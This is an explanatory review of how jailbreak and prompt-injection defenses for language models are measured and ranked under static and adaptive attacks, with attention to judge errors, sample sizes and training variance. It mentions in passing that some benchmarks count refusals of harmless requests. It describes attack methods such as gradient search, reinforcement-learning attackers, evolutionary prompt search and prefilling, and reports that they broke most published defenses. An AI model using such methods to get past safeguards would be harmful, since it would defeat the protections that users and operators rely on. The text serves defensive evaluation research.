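The team chose the attacks it thought most likely to work against each defense. One was gradient search, and another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions per test item and five attempts per session. The third was an evolutionary search of up to 800 queries, in which one language model proposed changes to earlier attempts and another scored the results from 1 to 10. The fourth set of attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

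MetaSecAlign's developers reported an ASR of 2% on the static attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, but the evolutionary search reached 96%. The ASR against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. Reinforcement learning succeeded on every request against circuit breakers, in every case against StruQ and on 98% of requests against RPO, where gradient search reached 96%. With Data Sentinel, the model did the attacker's task instead of its own about as accurately as an undefended model. Of the four filters, PIGuard had the lowest ASR, at 71%, and the other three ended at 90% or more.

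In 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. But the comparison favors the people, because up to 500 of them worked on a scenario, while the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search, so it's unclear whether a skilled person beats the search for the same effort. Still, people found working attacks in about nine scenarios where the search had failed after 800 adaptive queries, so even a strong adaptive test can miss attacks that work.

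### From wrong levels to a wrong order

The ASRs in the original evaluations of these defenses were wrong, often by more than 90 points. It is harder to say whether the order was wrong too. Nasr and colleagues warn that their own figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses, because they used different benchmarks, and that they did not aim to rank defenses. If most defenses end above 90%, the differences between them may also be too small to support a ranking.

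The case against static rankings therefore rests on an argument:

1. A static test gives only a lower bound on a defense's worst-case ASR.
2. Developers know the static tests and build their defenses with them in mind.
3. Some defenses fit the known attacks more closely than others, so their hidden gaps differ.
4. The order in a static test is therefore weak evidence of the worst-case order.

The first premise is true, but it also applies to adaptive tests. The second is well supported. Nasr and colleagues report that many developers use specific attack examples when designing a defense. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that training-based defenses usually take their examples from a handful of handwritten templates.

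The third premise is the weak point because it doesn't follow from the second. If all developers fit their defenses to the known attacks equally closely, the hidden gaps will be similar and the ranking will stay the same. Only measurements can show whether the ranking changes under adaptive attacks.

An appendix by Nasr and colleagues contains some. They ran one static attack and the evolutionary search on AgentDojo, with seven defenses that can be added to any model and with no defense:

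| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Llama 3.3 70B, static | Llama 3.3 70B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 28% | 99% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 33% | 82% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 35% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 25% | 100% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 31% | 94% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 23% | 95% |
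| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 1% | 61% |

Kendall's tau between the static and search results, calculated from these figures, is 0.68 on Gemini and 0.25 on Llama. On a third model, MetaSecAlign, it is 0.18. On a fourth, GPT-5 Mini, the static attack scored 0% in all eight cases, so it produces no ranking, while the search scored between 47% and 81%.

On Gemini, the static attack understated ASR by 62 to 75 points for every defense except MELON, where the gap was 89. These gaps were large but similar, so most of the ranking stayed the same. On Llama, the gaps ranged from 49 to 75 points, while all the static scores except PIGuard's were between 23% and 35%. The gaps varied too much for a ranking based on such small differences to hold. The gaps may also be less alike than they look, because ASR can't exceed 100%, so a score that starts at 30% can rise by at most 70 points.

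The table's benchmark had only 80 cases, so a difference of four points is about three cases. The attacker also had unequal information about the defenses. Its search received the filters' scores, but on Llama the attacker knew MELON's full design. Some of the change in order may come from how closely the team studied each defense.

### One set of defenses under both tests

No published study seems to have ranked the same jailbreak defenses under both a static test and a full adaptive attack. Two studies of prompt injection come closest.

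He et al. compared seven existing defenses, no defense, and their own defense, RETA. RETA trains an agent to check that each action serves the user's task. The researchers averaged the results separately for five static attacks and six adaptive ones. The table shows six of the nine entries for the model Qwen3-4B, with ranks in brackets.

| Defense | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
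| RETA | 2.9% (1) | 2.9% (1) |
| PIGuard | 3.3% (2) | 33.8% (9) |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% (3) | 12.5% (2) |
| MELON | 3.9% (4) | 20.8% (4) |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% (6) | 16.3% (3) |
| None | 33.3% (9) | 32.1% (8) |

The top four defenses scored within one point of each other on the static test, but their ASRs under adaptive attack range from 3% to 34%. PIGuard drops from second place to last. Tau between the two rankings is 0.47 across all nine entries and would be 0.82 without PIGuard. On a Llama 3.1 model, PIGuard again drops from second to last, and tau is 0.22.

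These adaptive attacks were not especially strong. They averaged an ASR of only 32.1% with no defense, even though the team ran them on 40 cases chosen because the undefended model had already proved vulnerable to simple attacks. The result also depends on how the attacks are combined. If each defense gets the highest ASR from either set instead of the average, tau rises to 0.67 on Qwen and falls to 0.14 on Llama. RETA's first place comes from its own developers, who had an interest in that result.

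Three of the rankings by Nasr and colleagues and the two by He and colleagues contain 144 pairs of defenses that neither test scored as a tie. The static and adaptive tests put 100 of these pairs (69%) in the same order, while guessing would get about half right. The argument's conclusion that a static order is weak evidence, but still some evidence, therefore holds.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses with one static attack and with an adaptive search of only six rounds. They used AgentDojo and a second benchmark, AgentDyn. Their text gives both results for four defenses on the model GPT-4o-mini:

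| Defense | AgentDojo, static | AgentDojo, adaptive | AgentDyn, static | AgentDyn, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 6.6% | 14.8% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 8.2% | 19.1% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 21.4% | 36.6% |

On AgentDojo, PIGuard drops from first to third under adaptive attack, which reverses two of the six pairs. On AgentDyn the order doesn't change, on this model or on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The static test got the ranking wrong on AgentDojo, where PIGuard let no attacks through, and right on AgentDyn, where all four defenses let some through. A score of zero may only mean that the defense recognizes the test prompts.

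Adaptive tests also gave conflicting results for PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues found it the most robust of the seven added defenses on three of four models, but in tests by He and colleagues it did no better than no defense. The two teams used different models and attacks, and may also have used the filter differently. Ma and colleagues, for example, deleted only the sentences that PIGuard flagged. One adaptive test is therefore not enough to establish the true ranking of defenses.

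A defense's type may predict how well it withstands adaptive attacks better than its static score does. DRIFT holds the agent to a plan based on the user's request, so an injected instruction can fail even if the agent tries to follow it. Other defenses of this type also had low ASRs under the adaptive search. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split. An adaptive attacker eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself, but 15,000 attacks extracted no secrets when the defense was a check written in ordinary program code.

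However, defenses with low ASRs can also make a model complete fewer ordinary tasks. DRIFT lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion rate on these tasks by 18 percentage points. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard lowered Gemini's rate from 74% to 39%, and they doubt that PIGuard would remain as robust if someone adjusted it to raise fewer false alarms.

### Equal conditions for jailbreak defenses

Studies of jailbreaks proper have compared defenses under equal conditions, but with little adaptation. Luo and Han tested single defenses and combinations of them, and gave each kind of attack the same number of queries whichever defense it faced. They started with 19 attacks and kept five. Their three recommended combinations reduced ASR by these proportions, averaged over the five attacks:

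| Combination | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards, a safety instruction and three output guards | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| Two input guards | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% |

The order carried over to newer models and to a new set of requests. But Luo and Han chose the five attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a specific defense. They considered choosing attacks for each defense but decided this could look like cherry-picking. Testing every attack against every defense would have cost too much.

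Adaptation probably wouldn't reverse the order of the first two rows. The first combination contains every guard in the second, plus one more guard and a safety instruction. Because the guards can only block, any prompt that gets through the larger set would also get through the smaller one, so the larger set is at least as robust against every attack. The safety instruction weakens this argument a little, since it changes the prompt that the model sees. The argument doesn't apply to the third row, which uses a different pair of input guards.

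Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, let the attacker take the defense into account, although only by choosing among nine fixed ways of rewriting a request. Their measure of risk looks at how an answer might begin. For each prompt, they forced the model to start with each of its 100 most likely first tokens, completed every opening 100 times, and recorded the share h(v) of harmful answers after each token v. The risk of a prompt is then

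risk = sum over v of π(v) × h(v)

where π(v) is the probability that the model starts with v, rescaled over the measured tokens. The defense makes dangerous openings less likely by lowering the score that the model gives each token before turning scores into probabilities:

new score = old score − 32 × estimated h(v)

It needs 1,600 trial answers per prompt, so it is a research tool that nobody could deploy. For each request, one attacker picked the rewriting that was most dangerous without the defense, and the other picked the one that was most dangerous with it. The table shows the risk that remained with the defense on:

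| Model | Choice ignores the defense | Choice accounts for the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 56.5% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 47.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 3.7% | 4.4% |

Accounting for the defense raised the measured risk on all three models without changing their order. The increases were about 30, 16 and 1 points, and the largest was on the model that already looked worst, so the differences between models grew. The order of the attacks did change, with average rank correlations of 0.585 to 0.791 between the two rankings.

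The test covered only three models, all with the same defense, so it provides little evidence about how different defenses would rank. A fairer test would let the attack adapt but give it the same information and number of queries against every defense. Ma and colleagues do roughly this for prompt injection, and the same approach could be used for jailbreaks.

### Attackers who don't adapt

One objection is that most real attackers don't adapt. Copying a prompt from a website is much like running a static test, so a company that mainly wants to reduce everyday misuse might reasonably rank its filters that way. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But once a skilled attacker publishes a working prompt, anyone can copy it, so a static test represents unsophisticated attackers only while its prompts are up to date.

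Ehghaghi and colleagues offer a related reply, that a defense has value if it makes attackers work harder. The search by Nasr and colleagues gives this some support. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success with no defense, 14 with either Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out cases where the search failed, but they separate defenses whose ASRs are bunched above 90%. For example, Protect AI and Model Armor both ended at 90% on Gemini, but Model Armor's median was only 22 queries.

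The human competition also suggests that defenses which all eventually fail can differ a great deal in how often they fail. Participants eventually beat every challenge, but on one task MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on. On another task, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it on five of six models. The team tested each defense on only one task, so these results can't rank the two.

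Nasr and colleagues are not convinced that such differences amount to security. They distinguish problems that no existing computer could solve from those that take a few days on rented hardware, and 46 automated queries require far less work than even the second kind. The extra work matters more if each failed attempt carries a risk, such as a suspended account.

Another objection to adaptive testing is its cost. Researchers broke more than 50 published image defenses, but in February 2025 Schwinn and colleagues predicted that the same was unlikely for language models, because the models are expensive to run and the attacks are inefficient. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve language model defenses. Most of that team worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so their result doesn't show that researchers with less money could do the same.

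*AutoDojo* provides better evidence. Its search had a 26.0% success rate against PIGuard after two rounds and 30.8% after twelve, compared with 0% for the static attack. In this case, nearly all of the gap came from the static attack's failure to adapt rather than its small budget, so a test can be adaptive even on a small budget.

It remains hard to tell whether a low ASR reflects a good defense or a poor search. Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing searches on problems with a known solution, such as a model trained to reveal a key only when it receives one hidden input. Since a working input exists, a search that doesn't find it is too weak. This would measure the hidden gap directly, at least for that model. They concede that such simplified problems may leave out much of what makes real systems vulnerable, so a search that finds the key could still miss the best attack on a deployed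 filter.

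## When a change of order is only a measurement error

Two evaluations can rank the same defenses differently even if neither attack is stronger. The testers may have counted successes in different ways, their judges may have made different mistakes, or one test may have had so few requests that chance decided the order. Attack strength is a good explanation for a reversal only after we have ruled out these causes.

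### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare ASRs to survival rates in medicine. It would be a mistake to compare one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate, even in a very large trial. An ASR similarly estimates a probability that depends on the harmful goals the requests represent, the attacker's conditions, the definition of success and the rule for combining several attempts. A comparison needs two things that testing more requests does not provide: conceptual coherence, meaning that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that each ASR measures its own probability accurately.

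A study of two attacks on Llama 2 13B compared success rates that were measured differently. An attack that varied the model's sampling settings succeeded on 89% of requests, and a gradient search succeeded on 31%. But the first attack could use the best of 392 responses to each request, while the gradient search had only one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 responses will include at least one harmful response 98% of the time. The 58-point lead therefore doesn't show that the first attack is better.

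Chouldechova and colleagues also measured the effect of repetition without any jailbreak. They sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B and sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The researchers who wrote the requests had reported 31% for a single response and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repeating the request seems to have worked almost as well as the best jailbreak.

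Temperature can also affect the order of models. On Llama 2 13B, the single-response ASR stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while ASR@49 kept rising with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance to others that had almost never succeeded. Two equally well-trained models could therefore tie at one attempt and differ widely at 49 because a tester ran them at different temperatures. That difference is an artifact of the test unless their developers deploy them at those temperatures.

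The requests can also distort the ranking. The same set of 160 includes questions about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering its ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. A model that answers harmless requests gets a higher ASR than one that refuses them, so the ranking partly measures overcaution.

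### Three ways to count successes

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models with 50 requests and judged the responses in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third is a Qwen3 model that uses written criteria to judge how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. The table shows each model's average attack success rate (ASR) over the eight attacks, calculated from the published results.

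| Judge | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 45% | 74% | 87% | Translation |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% | Translation |
| Qwen3 with written criteria | 10% | 23% | 47% | Persuasion |

The choice of judge changes the ranking of attacks. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching but 2.7% according to the Qwen3 judge, the lowest rate of the eight attacks. Of the 50 final Vicuna responses the team read, 31 just translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but doesn't help an attacker.

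The order of the three models is the same under every judge, partly because the results are averaged over eight attacks, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim any reversal. A tester who had run only one of those attacks, a rewriting attack, could have ranked Llama 2 as the least robust of the three using the classifier (60%) or the most robust using the Qwen3 judge (8%).

The judge also matters more as attempts increase. When the team sent Llama 2 each plain request 100 times, the ASR was 100% with keyword matching, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the Qwen3 judge. One researcher's informal reading gave about 42%. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 responses for 39.5% of requests, even when the model never gives a harmful answer. So when two defenses appear to cross at a large number of attempts, the judge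 may be the cause. The crossing between GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B described earlier appeared with only one of two judges.

### Judges that make different mistakes on different defenses

A judge that is equally wrong about every defense usually keeps them in the right order. Suppose it flags a share t of the harmful responses and a share f of the harmless ones. With one response per request, the measured ASR is on average

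measured ASR = t × true ASR + f × (1 − true ASR)

If t and f are the same for all defenses and t is larger than f, a higher true ASR always gives a higher measured ASR. The measured order can be wrong when t and f differ between defenses. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. For the first system, t is 76% and f is 16%, which gives a measured ASR of 46%. For the second, t is 90% and f is 30%, which gives 60%. The judge's errors cause the entire 14-point gap, and testing more requests would only make it look more certain.

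Solving the equation for the true ASR gives the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

corrected ASR = (measured ASR − f) / (t − f)

Testers estimate t and f by having people label a sample of responses. Correcting each system's ASR with the correct values for that system gives 50% for both. But if a tester pools the labels and uses the average values, 83% and 23%, for both systems, the corrected ASRs are 38% and 62%, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 23. A shared correction widens the gap between systems but never changes their order, so it can't fix a wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns that shared corrections are unreliable when the judge's quality differs between models, and that even a modest remaining bias can determine which of two nearly tied models ranks higher.

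Changing the judge can reverse the order of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge gave attack success rates of about 12.5% for o1 and 21.1% for Claude. If the two models were equally robust, a gap that large would arise by chance only 0.4% of the time. Human labels gave 8% and 10%, a gap that would arise by chance 38% of the time. The judge had overstated Claude's rate by about 11 points and o1's by 4.5, so using human labels removed most of o1's lead but did not change the order.

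Beyer and colleagues also compared two common judges on more than five million responses from 25 models. The judges' ASRs differed by up to 24 points, depending on the model. They had no human labels for these responses, so they can't say which judge was more accurate. They also note that Hughes and colleagues found more false alarms on models with circuit breakers than on ordinary models. A tester who relied on an automated judge alone would therefore underrate that defense.

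Judges that agree well with people on ordinary responses can still do poorly on harder ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges against more than 6,000 human labels, covering four models and five attacks, and reports that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was unusually hard because another automated judge had already flagged every response in it as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But an ASR counts flagged responses, so errors on them matter most.

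*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful responses the judge missed. Beyer and colleagues suggest having people check about 100 responses for every new attack or defense. That is enough to catch an error like the one in the o1 comparison, but not to correct a two-point difference.

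### Variation within one attack

Papers often report an attack under only one combination of settings. Beyer and colleagues ran the same gradient search on Llama 3.1 8B with small differences in the software, such as the prompt format and the model's numerical precision. All were choices a careful researcher might make. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message. If one team tests defense A and another tests defense B, a 14-point difference may come from the software rather than the defenses.

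Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting results for every variant of an attack that a team tries, along with two summary figures. The first, the Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM), shows how far the best variant is above the average:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 if all variants do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. The second, union coverage, is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. They tested a rewriting attack in nine variants and an attack that encodes the request in 36 variants, using 100 requests:

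| Attack | Model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Rewriting | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Encoding | Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Encoding | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Encoding | Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

Under the encoding attack, Llama ranks first, Qwen second and Mistral third by best ASR, the mean and union coverage. Single variants are much less reliable. Llama and Qwen have the same score on 25 of the 36 variants, nearly always 0%. Llama leads on six, by 16 to 39 points, and Qwen leads on five, by two to five points. With 100 requests, Qwen's leads are probably noise, but a tester who used only one of those five variants would still have reported the wrong order.

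Both measures depend on which variants the testers include. Most of the encoding variants never worked on Qwen, and including them raises the VSM. If we count only the six variants that share the most effective value of one setting, the VSM falls from 0.864 to 0.24, and the mean ASR is 39.5%. Union coverage also reflects a larger budget, here 36 attempts at each request, as with the six attacks that Li and colleagues combined. To show that variety helps, the testers would have to compare union coverage with the coverage from 36 attempts using the best variant alone, much as Chouldechova and colleagues compared jailbreaks with simple repetition.

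A real attacker would use the best variant, which is a reason to compare defenses by the best ASR alone. Maple and colleagues agree that the best ASR is worth reporting, but reply that it misses requests that only other variants break. For ranking defenses, the full list of results is more useful than either summary because it shows whether the order holds across variants. In the rewriting attack, Qwen had a higher ASR than Mistral in all nine variants, so the order held.

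### Identically trained models

A difference between two models may also be an accident of training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this with a design borrowed from twin studies. For each of 25 training-data recipes, they took three small models (one billion parameters each) that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from text. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training with different seeds, which made 150 models.

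The team collected 20 responses from each model to 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse each one. It then calculated how closely these rates matched between pairs of models, with a correction for the noise from using only 20 responses:

| The two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
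| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Two models from the same pretraining run are vulnerable to nearly the same prompts. A new run on the same data changes which prompts work almost as much as new data does. The seed hardly matters. Repeating one run with its original seed produced models that correlated with the old ones at only about 0.84, because small hardware and software effects made training diverge.

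Most rankings use the overall success rate instead of the list of vulnerable prompts, and the data matters more for the rate than for the list. It accounts for 49% of the variance in the rate between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. Even so, a single model's rate typically differs from its recipe's long-run average by 3.44 points, almost as much as the recipes differ from each other (about 3.5 points). When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

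The study compares data recipes, so applying its results to defenses is an inference. Suppose two developers each pretrain one model and use different methods of safety training. If each result varies by 3.44 points from run to run, the difference between them varies by 3.44 × √2, or about 4.9 points. A gap of less than nine or ten points could then easily come from variation between training runs. If both methods start from the same pretrained model, only the safety-training seed varies, which by the shares above adds about two points of variation per model. Comparing two filters on one finished model avoids this variation. Larger models may vary less or more, and these figures come from an automated judge that greatly overstated how often the models failed to refuse.

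Whether this variation counts as an error depends on the question. A company choosing between two finished models needs to know which one is safer, whatever the reason. A researcher who says one training method is safer than another is making a claim about models that haven't been trained yet, so they need several training runs of each method.

### How many requests a comparison needs

Chance remains even with a perfect judge and identical settings. Suppose a tester tries two defenses on separate random samples of requests and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists. If the true ASRs are p1 and p2, each defense needs about this many requests:

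n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| True ASRs | Requests per defense |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 40% and 60% | about 94 |

Beyer and colleagues report that most jailbreak benchmarks have 100 to 500 harmful requests. JailbreakBench has 100, StrongREJECT 313 and HarmBench 400, and some researchers use subsets of 40 or 50. A small benchmark can separate a good defense from a bad one, but it can't reliably rank two good ones. With 100 requests per defense and true ASRs of 1% and 2%, the safer defense gets the lower measured ASR only 61% of the time, the two tie 21% of the time, and the order is wrong the other 18%.

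More attempts per request don't make up for too few requests. A thousand responses to ten requests give a precise ASR for those ten but very little information about other requests. Many researchers also leave out the uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

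### Testing both defenses on the same requests

Most studies run every defense on the same requests, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Only requests that get past one defense but not the other help show which is safer. If the two defenses were equally good, each of these requests would be equally likely to get past either one. McNemar's test uses this assumption to calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. If all the requests get past the same defense, six are enough for significance at the 5% level, because the probability of that happening by chance is 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%.

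Pairing helps most when the defenses fail on the same requests. In the comparison of 1% with 2%, if every request that gets past the safer defense also gets past the other one, about 780 requests are enough instead of 2,300. If the failures are unrelated, pairing barely reduces the number of requests needed. Alotaibi and Ahmed found considerable overlap between the failures of different defenses, so pairing should usually help, though less than when the overlap is complete.

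The o1 comparison shows why researchers should publish results for each request. With human labels, o1 failed on about 25 of the 313 requests and Claude on about 31. Beyer and colleagues had only the totals, so they treated the two sets of results as independent. If Claude failed on every request that o1 failed on, plus six more, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.03, which most researchers would call significant. If the two models never failed on the same request, the p-value would be about 0.5.

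### The probability that an order is right

Someone choosing between two defenses wants to know how likely it is that the one with the lower score is really safer. A p-value is an awkward way to report a ranking because it doesn't measure this. A p-value of 0.38, for example, doesn't mean that the two models are equally safe, or that there is a 38% chance that the order is wrong.

The bootstrap can estimate the probability that defense A is safer than defense B. The tester draws requests at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, then recalculates both ASRs. After several thousand repetitions, the share in which A has the lower ASR is roughly this probability. If the test used several attempts per request, the tester has to keep all the attempts at a request together. With more than two defenses, the tester can use the same draws to count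 how often each one ranks first, second and so on.

The bootstrap works badly when a defense has almost no failures, because it only resamples the observed results. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every possible ASR as equally likely, then updates on the results, is better here. If A lets through none of 100 requests and B lets through one of 100, the probability that A is safer is only about 75%.

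For o1 and Claude, a similar calculation from the totals gives a probability that o1 is more robust of 99.8% with the automated judge's results and about 81% with the human labels. Both figures account only for the uncertainty from the choice of requests. The 99.8% was far too confident because it left out the judge's errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends stating which sources of randomness an interval includes, and the same should apply to these probabilities.

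A reversal in the order of two defenses is harder to establish than the order itself, because two comparisons have to be right instead of one. If each has an 81% chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that the order really changed is 66%. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, for example, SAGE's lead over LlamaGuard disappeared after 100 attempts, but the probability that LlamaGuard is really better at that point is only about two in three.

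The reversal between Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version, SafeRL, is much better supported. The two models share a pretraining run, and under both rewriting and gradient search, the gap in their ASR is more than six times the standard error from the choice of requests. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the reversal, but a judge that misclassifies one model's answers under one of the attacks could still account for part of it.

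## The evidence that cheap tests rank models well

We can learn how common reversals are only by comparing the rankings from a cheap test and an expensive one across many models, because even a well-supported reversal, like the one between Qwen3-4B and SafeRL, is a single case. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 33 open models. The cheapest test, which sends each harmful request once with no attack, ranked the models almost as the expensive test did. Three of the four researchers also worked on Beyer and colleagues' critique, which warned that noise can make fair comparisons of defenses impossible, so they had no particular reason to trust cheap tests.

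### 727 prompts per request

For the expensive test, the team combined six existing attacks:

| Attack | Method | Prompts per request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient search | 250 |
| AmpleGCG | A model trained to write adversarial endings | 200 |
| HumanJB | Templates written by people | 112 |
| AutoDAN | Genetic search | 100 |
| BEAST | Token-by-token search | 40 |
| PAIR | Rewriting by another model | 25 |

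The team sent all 727 of these prompts to the model, including intermediate ones that some attacks normally discard. A request counted as broken if two automated judges rated any of the responses harmful. With 300 requests and 33 models, the team made more than seven million attempts.

The team then compared the results with three cheap tests. The first was the plain request. The second was prefilling, in which the tester starts the model's answer with words of agreement and lets the model continue. The third was an embedding-space attack, which changes the model's internal representation of the prompt, as Schwinn and Geisler did against circuit breakers.

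On one high-end processor, the full set of six attacks took an average of 1,731 seconds per request. A plain request or a prefilled answer took about one second, and an embedding-space attack took about five. For 300 requests, the six attacks would take 144 hours per model, and plain requests would take about five minutes.

Across six model families, the ranking from plain requests had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 and a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the ranking from the six attacks. (The workshop version by Beyer and colleagues gives a Spearman correlation of 0.97.) Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.83 means that the two rankings order about one pair of models in twelve differently. The other two cheap tests had lower taus of 0.61 and 0.73, or about one pair in five and one in seven. Beyer and colleagues consider prefilling to be generally the weakest of the three.

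Plain requests also ranked variants of one model, Llama 3 8B, at least as well as the other cheap tests. They again did best at ranking versions of that model that the team had given between 1 and 300 steps of circuit-breaker training. This is probably the most practical use of the result, since a developer can pick a promising point to stop training without spending 144 hours on each version.

### Why plain requests rank models well but predict ASR badly

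Most of the models answered fewer than 5% of plain requests, and the six attacks succeeded nearly every time on the other models. A plain ASR of 2% is therefore a poor predictor of the ASR under attack. Among the Llama variants, the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, was only 0.62.

A simple example shows how a test can get the order right and the level wrong. Suppose the expensive attack multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by 150 for every model:

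| ASR, plain requests | ASR, expensive attack |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 43% |
| 2% | 75% |
| 5% | 89% |
| 30% | 98% |

The order is identical, but under attack the gap between the first two models grows from 1.5 points to 32, and the gap between the last two shrinks from 25 points to about 10.

Robust models therefore differ very little on the plain test, and detecting the differences takes many requests. If one model answers 1% of plain requests and another answers 3%, both will score zero on a 20-request test 44% of the time. With 300 requests, this almost never happens. Beyer and colleagues found that embedding-space attacks ranked models better with fewer than 50 requests, while plain requests ranked them better with 50 or more.

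Item response theory, a method for analyzing exams, puts a number on this. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, apply it to safety benchmarks by treating models as test-takers and prompts as exam questions. In their model, the information that one prompt gives about a test-taker is

information = a² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that the model passes and a is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. The formula gives the same result if p is the chance of failure. With equal a, a prompt on which the model fails 1% of the time gives only a twenty-fifth as much information as one on which it fails half the time. By this measure, 300 plain requests are worth about twelve prompts of ideal difficulty.

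Beyer and colleagues expect tests to need more plain requests as models improve. If a model answers one plain harmful request in a thousand, a test needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. At one second each, that would still take less than an hour, but few benchmarks have that many harmful requests.

### How far the result reaches

The six attacks were expensive but generic, because the team ran them with their recommended settings and did not adapt them to any defense. The study shows that a very cheap test can predict the ranking from a large set of ready-made attacks. It does not test whether a cheap test can predict the ranking under an attacker who has studied each defense. The 33 models included versions with circuit breakers, a defense that Nasr and colleagues later broke on every request.

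The models were also small, mostly under ten billion parameters, and had no separate filters. Filters are likely to make rankings based on plain requests less reliable, because a filter that catches openly harmful requests but misses reworded ones, as LlamaGuard did on Llama 3 8B, could move a model to the top of the ranking without making it any safer against rewording.

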